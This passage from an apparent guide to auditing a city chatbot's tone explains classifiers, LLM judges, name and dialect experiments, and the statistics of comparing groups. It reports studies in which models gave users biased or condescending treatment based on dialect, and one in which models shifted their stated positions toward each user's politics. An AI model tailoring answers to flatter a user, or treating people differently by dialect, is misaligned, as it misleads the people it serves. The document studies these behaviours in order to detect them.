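A classifier learns from examples instead of following a fixed list. People label many sentences as formal or informal, or polite or rude, and a program learns to predict those labels from the wording so that it can score new text. Islam used a formality classifier to compare the average scores of messages written for men and for women. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, measured politeness in workplace documents with a classifier based on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory that politeness protects other people's dignity and freedom of action.

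A classifier can respond to combinations of words that a word list would miss, but it also learns its labellers' biases, such as a tendency to hear a dialect as rude. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which automated content moderation systems disproportionately labelled African American English (AAE) as rude even when its content was not derogatory.

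If the city's chatbot always answers in standard English, this error may not affect the audit much. But if the chatbot sometimes answers AAE speakers in AAE, the classifier could rate those replies as ruder just because of their dialect. The auditor can test for this beforehand by scoring pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in each dialect. If the classifier rates the AAE versions as ruder, the auditor cannot use its scores to compare replies in the two dialects.

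### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the replies of the system under audit. The auditor can ask it to rate a single reply, perhaps from 1 to 5 for respect, or to choose the more respectful of two. Unlike a word count, a judge can take the situation into account. If its instructions explain that the benefit office caused a delay, it may recognise that a reply reproaching the user for that delay is unfair.

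Van Koevering and Field tried a small paired comparison. They rewrote real requests for workplace documents in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women's language, such as hedges and "we", and one with features associated with men's. GPT-4 wrote documents in response to each style. It then compared them and chose which author seemed more competent, more senior, smarter and more powerful, or declared a tie.

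On competence, the judge chose the document from the "men's" style 25 times and the one from the "women's" style 11 times, and declared a tie 67 times. The "men's" style won 69% of the comparisons that were not ties, but about two thirds of all comparisons were ties. The run was also incomplete and used one judgement per pair, and the researchers treat it as a preliminary check. Auditors who report such a result should always give the number of ties.

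A well-known weakness of LLM judges is that they may favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Van Koevering and Field randomised the order, which stops this effect from consistently helping one group. A stricter precaution is to run every comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes.

Judges also tend to prefer longer texts, even when the extra words add nothing. If the chatbot writes longer replies to one group, a judge may rate those replies as warmer or more helpful just because they are longer. The auditor can check whether the gap in ratings persists when the paired replies are similar in length.

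A judge may also favour text from its own model. This self-preference matters most when a city compares chatbots from several providers. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Self-preference matters less when both texts come from the same model, as in Van Koevering and Field's test, because it should help both equally. The judge might still overlook faults typical of its own writing.

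### Judging texts side by side

Comparing two replies directly can magnify the judge's prejudices, Kondapally and colleagues found, though it seems a natural way to detect a subtle difference in tone. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with standard American English versions that expressed the same intent. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini) rated the texts from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including politeness, rudeness, intelligence and laziness. The models rated each text on its own and, in a separate test, rated both versions together.

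Even when the models rated tweets one at a time, they generally gave the standard English versions higher scores on good traits and lower scores on bad ones. The effect size (d) for this gap is the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A d of about 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. For ratings of how articulate the tweets were, d was roughly 0.59 to 0.69.

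The gaps grew for most traits when the models rated the two versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. Labeling the dialects widened these gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. The pattern may not hold for every model, though. When the team tested other versions of Llama without dialect labels, side-by-side rating did not consistently increase the bias.

An average difference can also hide unequal treatment, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For this reason the team also calculated the average size of the gaps while ignoring their direction:

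gap = (1 / N) × Σ |score of standard version − score of AAE version|

N is the number of pairs, and the paper rescales the result. If a judge rates the AAE version two points lower in half the pairs and two points higher in the other half, d is zero, but the gap before rescaling is 2. An auditor of tone can use the same calculation to check whether a chatbot treats people erratically even if neither group does worse overall.

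This study rated tweets rather than a chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show that paired judging always exaggerates bias. The two tweets in each pair meant the same thing, so any gap in their ratings was an error, and comparing them made the error larger. One of the two replies about rent is more respectful than the other, so a judge that reports a larger gap when it compares them may be detecting more of that difference.

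Paired judging is risky when the judge can tell which reply went to the dialect speaker, either because the reply is in dialect or because the judge also reads the user's message. The judge's bias may then add to the chatbot's, and the auditor cannot separate the two. It is safer to hide the users' messages and have the judge score each reply alone. If the judge needs to know what the user wanted, the auditor can supply the same neutral summary for both replies, such as "The tenant's benefit is late and the tenant asks what help is available". Side-by-side comparison is still useful for finding pairs that a person should read, but it is a poor way to measure the size of a gap.

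Asking a judge to be fair isn't enough. In tests by Kondapally and colleagues, such instructions often reduced the bias, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. They also retrained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the effect size for about half the traits when Llama rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was less reliable when it compared them.

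### Checking the scores against human readers

To check whether the scores match what readers perceive, the auditor asks people to rate a sample of the scored replies. These raters should not know which user received a reply or how the instrument scored it. Some should belong to the group concerned, because outsiders may miss an insult or see one where the group does not.

Human raters also disagree with one another, so the auditor first has to measure how well they agree. One common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

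α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Van Koevering and Field asked four people to judge whether rewritten requests still asked for the same thing as the originals, without telling them which style each request was in. They excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other three reached an alpha of only 0.45, although a majority of them judged that 57 of the 60 requests had kept their meaning. Condescension is probably harder to agree on than whether a request has kept its meaning. If the human raters rarely agree, the auditor can't treat their average as the right answer, and a close match to it is weak evidence that an automated judge is accurate.

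Van Koevering and Field's human raters assessed the requests, not the scores of the documents written in response, so the study does not show that readers would notice the differences in formality it measured. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used only automatic measures and recommend that later studies include human evaluation.

The auditor should report agreement with people separately for each demographic axis, such as sex, race, age or dialect, because an instrument can work well for one and badly for another. In OpenAI's study of user names, the LLM judge agreed with people more closely about gender than about race. An overall figure can hide such differences. Suppose people and a judge each label 200 replies as respectful or disrespectful and agree on 180 of them, or 90%. They might agree on 152 of the 160 replies from a test of gender (95%) but only 28 of the 40 from a test of dialect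 (70%). Guessing between two equally common labels would produce 50% agreement, so 70% is a weak basis for a finding about dialect.

If the judge makes the same mistakes about replies to both groups, a real gap will usually look smaller than it is. But if it wrongly labels replies to dialect speakers as disrespectful more often than replies to other users, it will produce a gap where none exists. The auditor should therefore measure, for each group, how often the judge labels respectful replies as disrespectful and disrespectful replies as respectful. Where these rates differ between groups, the auditor should have people rate the replies on that axis instead.

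## Experiments that change the user's name or stated identity

The simplest change an auditor can make to the user is a different name or statement of identity, with the rest of the request kept the same. Social scientists developed this design to test employers and public offices, and their experience explains much of what can go wrong when auditors use it on chatbots.

### Correspondence audits of people

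In a correspondence audit, researchers send organisations invented letters or applications that differ only in the sender's apparent group, then compare the responses. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented CVs to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. Half the CVs had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively African American names, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the two sets of applicants were equally qualified on average. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African American ones.

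The researchers used Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 to pick names that were far more common in one race than the other. They asked people in public places in Chicago to guess a person's race from each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because many people did not associate them with African Americans, even though they were distinctive in the records.

About 88% of employers treated White and African American applicants equally, usually because they called nobody back. 8.4% favoured White applicants and 3.5% favoured African American ones. The discrimination is visible only when the results are combined across employers, and for the same reason a single pair of chatbot replies proves little about bias.

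Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) studied a situation closer to that of a public chatbot in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*. In spring 2015 they emailed 19,079 local offices in the United States, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs. Each email asked a simple question, such as when the office opened or which documents a parent needed to enrol a child. The sender's name was Jake Mueller, Greg Walsh, DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington. Offices answered 71.7% of the emails from the two White names and 68.0% of those from the two Black names. The gap was widest among sheriffs, at about 7 percentage points, and they found no gap at job centres.

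The team also counted how many replies were cordial, meaning that they addressed the sender by name or contained a word such as "Hi", "Dear" or "Thank". This measure is crude, since a rude reply can also contain these words. Replies to White names were cordial 73.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Black names. Replies to the two groups were about equally long and equally quick, so measuring only length and speed would have missed this difference.

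Tone can be scored only when an office replies to an email. If the least friendly offices were also the ones that ignored Black senders, scoring only the replies would make the treatment of those senders look better than it was. Counting every email, answered or not, avoids this problem. By that measure, about 53 of every 100 emails from White names brought a cordial reply, compared with 46 of every 100 from Black names. If a chatbot refuses some users, an auditor can likewise count every request, including the refused ones.

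Chatbots are easier to audit than employers in one way. An auditor can ask a model with no memory of earlier chats the same question under different names, as often as needed, while an employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names. But it is harder to state the user's identity realistically in a chat than on a CV, because few people introduce themselves before asking a question about, for example, housing benefit.

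### Career advice for eight stated identities

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues solved this problem by having the user state an identity. They combined two ages, two sexes and two national origins into eight identities and put each one before the same 30 career questions, so each model wrote 240 replies. They collected the replies in December 2025 and January 2026. Every reply had to follow a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words, with recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan. They also set the models' randomness low. These choices make replies easier to compare, but they leave less room for tone to vary than an ordinary conversation would.

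Neither model refused a request. The average scores for tone were as follows, with sentiment on VADER's scale from −1 to 1.

| Stated identity | GPT-4 hedging | GPT-4 sentiment | Llama hedging | Llama sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older woman, US-born | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Older woman, immigrant | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Older man, US-born | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Older man, immigrant | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
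| Younger woman, US-born | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Younger woman, immigrant | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Younger man, US-born | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Younger man, immigrant | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

For each of the 30 questions, the team subtracted one identity's score from the other's, then averaged these paired differences. The subtraction removes variation between the questions themselves. For example, answers about asking for a raise may contain more hedges than answers about laying out a CV, whoever asks.

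By effect size, GPT-4's largest gap in hedging was between older women and younger men, both born in the United States. The average difference was 0.33 and the standard deviation of the differences was about 0.67, so the effect size was:

d = 0.33 / 0.67 ≈ 0.5

The p-value was 0.012, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.2% of such comparisons if identity made no difference. GPT-4's average gap between younger immigrant men and older US-born women was slightly wider, at 0.37, but it varied more between questions (d = 0.41, p = 0.033). Llama's replies to older immigrant women were less positive than its replies to younger immigrant men (d = 0.39, p = 0.047). The two models shared no pattern in politeness.

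The hedging gap is only a small difference in wording, though its effect size of 0.5 is conventionally called "medium". If the published hedging scores are counts per reply, as seems likely, GPT-4 gave younger US-born men one extra "might" or "could" in every three replies, which a user reading a single reply could hardly notice. The effect size compares the gap with how much it varies from question to question, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice the gap.

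The pattern was largest for younger men, but it seems to be mostly about age. In the published averages, GPT-4's hedging score is 0.68 across all the younger identities and 0.48 across the older ones, while the gaps by sex and by national origin are only about 0.06 each.

### Many comparisons and few questions

Comparing all 28 pairs of identities on four measures of tone for two models takes 224 tests. If identity had no effect, about 11 of those tests would still produce a p-value below 0.05 on average.

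The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence when running more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for the 28 pairs on one measure and one model:

0.05 / 28 ≈ 0.0018

The smallest p-value in the paper, 0.012, is almost seven times the Bonferroni-corrected threshold. The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when tests overlap, as they do here because each identity appears in seven pairs. But Holm's method, a common and less strict alternative, applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so the result would still not be significant. It would have been better to name three comparisons in advance (age, sex and national origin) and use all 240 replies for each.

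Failing the correction does not show that GPT-4 treated everyone alike, because the study was too small to detect modest gaps. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. For paired differences, the number of pairs needed is roughly:

n = (a + b)² / d²

Here a depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual 0.05, while b depends on the desired power and is 0.84 for 80%. Correcting for 28 tests raises a to about 3.12.

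| True effect size | Pairs needed for one test | Pairs needed after correcting for 28 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 196 | about 390 |

Thirty questions are therefore nearly enough to detect a medium effect in a single planned test, as the team says, but they give only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 30 pairs, a gap usually needs an effect size of about 0.37 for its p-value to fall below 0.05, so the study could report a true effect of 0.2 as significant only by overstating it. The three significant results above, at 0.39, 0.41 and 0.50, may well be overstated for this reason.

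The team collected one reply for each question and identity, so each difference mixes the effect of identity with the model's random choice of words. Averaging several replies reduces the random part. If V is how much the true gap varies between questions, R is the random variance of a single reply, and k is the number of replies per version, the variance of the measured difference for a question is:

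V + 2R / k

Suppose V is 0.05 and R is 0.20, values chosen to match the standard deviation of 0.67 in the hedging result. With one reply per version, the variance is 0.45. With ten, the variance falls to 0.09 and the standard deviation falls to 0.30. A gap of 0.33 hedges would then have an effect size of 1.1 instead of 0.5, although users would get the same replies as before. An auditor should therefore report gaps in plain units, such as hedges per reply, as well as effect sizes. Extra replies also do not reduce V, so the auditor needs more questions to learn whether a gap holds across the questions people ask.

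### When a stated identity invites tailoring

A person who begins a request with "I am a younger male immigrant professional" presumably expects the answer to take this into account, since people rarely mention facts they consider irrelevant. Models learn from what people write, so a model may change its answer because it interprets the statement as an instruction to do so. The change can still be harmful, but it does not show how the model would respond to a younger immigrant man who had not mentioned any of this.

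*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) found large differences in feedback when the prompt stated a pupil's identity. The Stanford team asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-grade pupils as a middle school English teacher would. Newer models have since overtaken all four. One version of the prompt gave no information about the pupil. Others added a single sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

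The same essays received different comments depending on how the added sentence described the pupil. Words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful" were more common, and words such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less common, when it described the pupil as Black than when it described the pupil as White. Comments for Hispanic pupils focused on English grammar, much like those for pupils still learning English. Girls received more personal praise, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while boys were more often asked for evidence and reasoning. GPT-4o advised one pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

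The models gave Black pupils more praise but less criticism and less advice on how to improve their arguments. An audit that counted only positive words might have concluded that the models treated these pupils better. Tan and colleagues compare this to findings that some teachers overpraise minority pupils and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The researchers did not test whether the comments led to worse revisions, so the harm to learning is plausible but unmeasured.

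To estimate the size of the shift, the team listed the 20 words most typical of the comments for each described group and calculated what share of each comment came from that list. The words on the list for Black pupils made up about 1.0% of the comments when the prompt gave no description and 2.9% when it described the pupil as Black. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the team chose the words from the same comments in which it then counted them. Choosing the words from comments on half the essays and counting them in comments on the other half would have avoided this.

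Describing a pupil as White also raised the share of words from the "Black" list, by about a third. Mentioning any race seems to have prompted some talk of identity. The request encouraged this, because it asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then supplied one fact about the student. A city could accidentally do the same if its benefits system gave the chatbot each claimant's age and sex along with an instruction to meet the claimant's needs.

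Islam's audit, published in January 2026, explicitly asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a 2024 version of Mistral Large to tailor messages to demographic groups. It asked for 50-word messages encouraging a particular group, such as women aged 25 to 44 in the Southwest, to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each model wrote 440 messages, one for every combination of sex, age group, region and theme.

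All three models wrote less formally for people aged 18 to 24 than for older groups. Llama 3.3 wrote more formally for women than for men (p = 0.001), while the other two models showed no significant difference. All three wrote with more certainty for men, by 0.12 to 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The certainty results are statistically firmer than the hedging result for GPT-4. Islam tested four features for sex differences in three models, so a Bonferroni threshold for the 12 tests would be about 0.0042, and all three p-values for certainty are below it (0.0003, 0.0025 and 0.0035).

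The certainty gap is harder to interpret. Islam's list of hedges includes "can", so a slogan such as "Together, we can power progress" counts as uncertain. Some of the gap may arise because the models wrote more rallying slogans for women. All three models also wrote slightly more commands for women, though only Mistral's difference was significant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models simply use timid language for women.

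These two results apply most directly to a public body that uses a model to write separate leaflets or reminders for men and women, or for young and old people. Islam asked for messages aimed at a group, so some difference was expected. Neither result shows that these models would address a woman less confidently if she asked about her own heating bill.

Auditors can partly separate tailoring from bias with two extra versions of each request. The first leaves out the identity. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues had no such baseline, so they could not tell whether GPT-4 added hedges for younger men or removed them for older women. The second states something irrelevant, such as "I am left-handed". If that sentence changes the tone as much as "I am an immigrant" does, the model is probably reacting to the presence of a personal statement rather than to the group it names.

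### Identity disclosed over a conversation

People also reveal who they are gradually, through opinions and details, without stating it outright. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) simulated this in 7,500 scripted conversations. The invented users differed in political identity rather than a demographic trait such as age or race, and the study measured the models' positions and refusals, not their tone. But the same method would suit an audit of tone. The study tested recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

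The user greeted the model, explained why a topic was on their mind, and gave their view of it over several messages. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, followed by two requests for a straight answer. As a baseline, some conversations started with the question. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of model, topic and identity, and registered the plan before collecting the data.

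On abortion, the models differed sharply in how often they took a position and for whom. GPT-5.5 refused to take a position in only 7% of its answers. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda's count of refusals includes replies that set out both sides without choosing one, so users who got such replies still received information.

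Claude's result shows why an auditor should analyse refusals and scores together. Claude took a position so rarely that its few answers are a poor guide to how it treats each group. Its apparent shift toward the user's opinion did not hold when Timoneda recalculated the results under different assumptions about the missing answers. The difference in how often each group got an answer still holds, because it is calculated from all users.

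Some adjustments built up gradually. DeepSeek's replies moved about three times as far toward the user's side after the last statement of opinion as after the first. Claude's replies leaned neither way through three statements, then tilted toward strongly conservative users after the fourth. An audit that sent a single message would have missed much of this. If a housing chatbot keeps earlier messages, its replies could also become more or less patient as a conversation goes on, and an auditor would have to score several consecutive replies to detect the change.

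### What else a name conveys

A name is a more natural cue than a stated identity, but it conveys several things at once. When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions of pupils with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same patterns appeared, but the effects were smaller, less consistent and noisier. The models may tailor their responses less to a name than to an explicit label, or they may not always have connected the name with the intended group, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

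Social class is the best-known complication. If parents with less education favour certain names, an employer who rejects those names may be responding to class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given their babies that name, and found little relationship. Giulietti and colleagues sent a second round of emails in which every sender signed as an estate agent, a middle-income job. The racial gap in replies was still 3.7 percentage points, and the gap in cordiality was also unchanged. They note that class may still have an effect, because recipients may not have noticed the job title.

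Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. The people in Bertrand and Mullainathan's birth records were in their twenties when the CVs went out, a believable age for a clerical applicant, but by 2026 they were about 47 to 52. An auditor who compares "Greg" and "Tyrone" from that study with "Juan" may unintentionally be comparing age groups.

Nationality is even harder to separate from the other things a name suggests. A user named Juan could be a US citizen whose family has spoken English for generations, a recent immigrant, or someone writing from Mexico. A chatbot that simplified its English for him might be responding to his ethnicity or inferring his first language. If it mentioned immigration rules, it would be inferring his legal status, and each of these faults needs a different correction.

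Before the main test, an auditor can ask people to guess the race, class, age and nationality that each candidate name suggests, then choose sets of names that differ mainly in the characteristic under test. Asking the model for the same guesses also helps, but only as a rough check, since Tonneau and colleagues found that a dialect could change a model's advice even when the model did not infer the user's group.

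### Replies that share a name or a question

Individual names get different results even when the auditor chooses them carefully. In the email experiment, offices answered DeShawn Jackson 69.1% of the time and Tyrone Washington 66.9%, which is 2.6 and 4.8 points below the rate for the White names. Giulietti and colleagues suspect that the surnames explain the difference, because about 90% of Americans named Washington are Black, compared with 53% of those named Jackson.

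Replies that share a name tend to resemble one another, so a thousand replies to one name contain less information about a group than a thousand replies to a thousand names. Statisticians call this clustering. A rough formula for the equivalent number of independent replies is:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent replies is N / (1 + (m − 1)r), where N is the total number of replies, m is the number per name, and r is the correlation between replies to the same name. If an auditor collects 100 replies for each of 20 names, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the 2,000 replies worth about 336 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the results look far more certain than they are.

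Bertrand and Mullainathan's result remained significant when they allowed for correlation within first names or within employers. Giulietti and colleagues made a similar check, and their margin of uncertainty grew only slightly. But they used only two names per race, so no calculation on their data can show whether other names would have produced the same result.

Responses also cluster by question. Tan and colleagues used 600 essays but only two assignments, one on community service and one on a landform on Mars. When they analysed the assignments separately, the words most typical of each racial or gender group overlapped by only 24% to 38% between the two. For groups defined by learning needs or motivation, the overlap was 63% to 72%. They counted only exact matches, so the themes may have been more stable than the words. Still, a finding about how a model praises Black pupils' essays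 on community service may not apply to their essays on Mars.

Each of Timoneda's conversations contains three scored answers, which are likely to be similar. The main results held after accounting for this clustering, and the p-value for one minor DeepSeek result fell from 0.069 to 0.006, which shows that the adjustment does not always weaken a finding. The larger limitation is that all 50 conversations for a given identity and topic followed the same script. They show how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same, but not how much they vary across the different wordings that users with the same politics might choose.

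In a chatbot audit, the number of different names and questions matters more than the total number of replies. The auditor should analyse the names and questions as samples from larger populations, for instance with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between groups while allowing each name and each question its own effect.

### Showing that a gap is small

A city will often want evidence that its chatbot treats people alike, but a p-value above 0.05 does not provide it. In Amiri-Margavi and colleagues' study, GPT-4's replies were 0.12 more positive toward older US-born men than toward younger ones, with a p-value of 0.164. The 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.03 to 0.28, so the true gap could have been zero or more than twice the one observed.

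The absence of refusals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each model answered only 30 questions per identity. A model that refused one in twenty of a group's requests would still answer all 30 about a fifth of the time.

An equivalence test requires the auditor to show that the gap between two groups is small, whereas a standard test assumes there is no gap until the data show one. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The auditor concludes that the groups receive equivalent treatment only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside that margin. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval and fails, so a city can't pass by testing too little.

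If the margin is an effect size of 0.2 and there is truly no gap, an auditor needs about 214 pairs for an 80% chance of passing:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.2² ≈ 214

Given the variability in GPT-4's hedging scores, that margin would be about one extra hedge in every seven or eight replies. To find out whether readers would care about such a gap, the auditor could ask people to rate replies with and without the extra hedges.

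Equivalent replies are also weak evidence of equal treatment if the model never registered the cue. Timoneda checked for this by including pineapple on pizza, a topic harmless enough that caution was unlikely to suppress tailoring. All six models shifted toward the user's taste, so Gemma's uniform refusals on abortion could not be due to an inability to adapt. An auditor of the housing chatbot could similarly test the same names or statements on the underlying model with a question that invites tailoring, such as a request for music recommendations. If the model recommends the same songs to a 68-year-old and a 20-year-old, identical replies about rent are weak evidence of how it treats age.

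## Experiments that change how the user writes

Many people who write to a chatbot never state their age, sex or race, but every message has a style. Auditors can keep a request the same and change its dialect, spelling, grammar or directness. Keeping the request the same is difficult because wording that hints at who the user is can also change what the user seems to want.

### Writing one request in two styles

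An auditor can ask native speakers of a dialect to write the requests. This gives natural text but little control, since two people who write about late rent will mention different details.

Rules give much more control. Kou and colleagues used word lists for vocabulary and spelling together with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies a dialect's recorded grammatical features to standard text. To put one request into African American English (AAE), the rules changed "keeps dragging me" to "keep dragging me", dropped the "has" from "has been canceled", replaced "you" with "y'all" and left everything else the same. The method also scales well. *DIA-HARM* (2026), a test of disinformation detectors, used Multi-VALUE to build 195,000 samples covering 50 English dialects. But rules can combine features in ways or at rates that no real speaker would. Kou and colleagues did not match their rates to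 authentic text or have people judge how natural the results sounded.

The third method is to have a language model do the rewriting, as Van Koevering and Field did with GPT-4. A model can add hedges or warmth, which are hard to reduce to rules, but it may also make changes that nobody asked for.

Whatever the method, the auditor should check that the cue is present, that the meaning has survived and that the text looks real. Van Koevering and Field's rewrites did well on the first two checks but had trouble with realism. On a scale from 1 to 5, three raters gave real requests an average of 4.37 for realism, rewrites in a "men's" style 4.33 and rewrites in a "women's" style only 3.35. The two sets of rewrites therefore differed in realism as well as style, and a model might respond to either difference. The raters did not agree closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35), but a gap of about one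 point is hard to dismiss.

### What models associate with a dialect

Much of the research on dialect borrows from the matched guise technique, which sociolinguists developed in the 1960s. Listeners hear one person say the same thing in different accents and rate the character of each speaker, usually without knowing that the speakers are the same person. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this to language models. They gave models text in African American English or standard American English and examined which adjectives the models were likely to use to describe the writer. The models included GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*.

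The models associated African American English (AAE) with stereotypes more negative than any about African Americans that experimenters had recorded from people. When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the models' answers were more positive. Hofmann and colleagues call the hidden associations covert racism. They found that training on human preferences widened the gap between covert and overt stereotypes, because it improved the models' answers about the group without removing the associations with its dialect.

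AAE and standard American English differ in social prestige and in the race people usually assume their speakers to be, so comparing the two cannot show which difference affects a model's response. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but come from the same country. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. They measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

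Abdullah and Orji collected over half a million scores and found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. They argue that any difference in scores must come from the dialect, since the meaning stays the same. But models also understand some dialects better than others, so a model that has seen little Nigerian Pidgin may produce odd scores partly because it has misread the sentence.

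Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed both researchers. Abdullah explained that the bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, not in the text it writes, so ordinary tests of its output will miss it. This also limits the experiment's use in an audit of tone. The experiment shows what a model associates with a speaker, but a tenant who writes to the city's chatbot sees only the reply, which may be courteous. The associations matter more directly if the housing office uses the same model to rank applicants.

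In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers to judge ChatGPT's replies to several varieties of English. They found more condescension in replies to non-standard varieties than in replies to standard ones. This is closer to what the tenant would experience, because the judges read actual replies and belonged to the groups concerned. As Kou and colleagues note, the study also found that ChatGPT usually answered speakers of AAE, Singlish and Nigerian English in standard English, and that asking it to imitate a dialect led to more stereotyping. OpenAI has since replaced the models the study tested.

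### Requests in styles associated with women and men

Differences between women's and men's writing are subtler than differences between dialects. Linguists have found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). Men on average write more directly and use "I" more, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

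Van Koevering and Field, of Johns Hopkins University, tested whether such features change the documents a model writes. In their August 2026 study, they used 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in both styles. The "women's" versions of the email requests averaged 9.0 hedges, compared with 3.3 in the "men's" versions.

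The researchers then gave both versions to four older models: GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. Across the models, requests in the "women's" style generally produced documents with shorter words and easier sentences. The effect was strongest for emails and job applications. The researchers measured formality and politeness only for GPT-4, using the Heylighen-Dewaele score for formality.

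| Document | Formality after "women's" style | Formality after "men's" style | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60.2 | 63.1 | below 0.001 |
| Job application | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.002 |
| Resignation letter | 59.7 | 61.0 | 0.24 |

The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.033 for the resignation letters, perhaps from a test that compared the replies in pairs. With only 27 letters, neither figure is strong evidence. The gap for emails is better supported but small. In a 200-word email, replacing one pronoun with a noun raises the score by 0.5 points, so a gap of 2.9 points equals about six such replacements.

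GPT-4's politeness did not differ significantly for any type of document, although the "women's" requests were between 7 and 60 times as polite as the "men's". The researchers suggest that models fit their politeness to the kind of document rather than to the user's manner. The measured confidence and authority of the writing did not differ significantly either.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added an instruction such as "Sign off as" followed by a common woman's or man's name. The names had no significant effect on the length, vocabulary, readability or hedging of the documents. The style of the request still affected readability and vocabulary in emails and job applications. For job applications, the "women's" style lowered the average grade level from about 13.7 to 13.3. But the earlier finding that GPT-4 wrote shorter emails for the "women's" style was no longer significant.

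The experiment also doesn't firmly rule out an effect of names. Emails for the "women's" style averaged 193 words with a woman's name and 210 with a man's. That gap could be chance, but it also shows how imprecise the measurement is. A name in a sign-off instruction may also affect a model's output less than a name the model has stored for the user. Still, an auditor who had tested only names could have concluded that GPT-4 treated everyone alike and missed an effect of wording.

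The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. The classifier identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%. Both accuracies peaked at the same layer, and the researchers suggest that the model may be using style as a stand-in for gender.

This is weak evidence that the model infers a user's gender. The classifier had already reached 96.2% for style after the first layer, which it could do by detecting words such as "maybe". The researchers describe the two signals as largely independent. The result shows that information about style is available to the model, which is unsurprising because the style is visible in the requests.

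### Whether the model copied the user's style

The replies may be plainer because people write informally to a chatbot and it copies them. Van Koevering and Field tested this on GPT-4 by measuring how well each feature of a request predicted the same feature of the reply. They report R², the share of the variation in a feature across replies that the same feature of the requests accounts for. An R² of 0 means the request's feature predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts the reply's feature perfectly.

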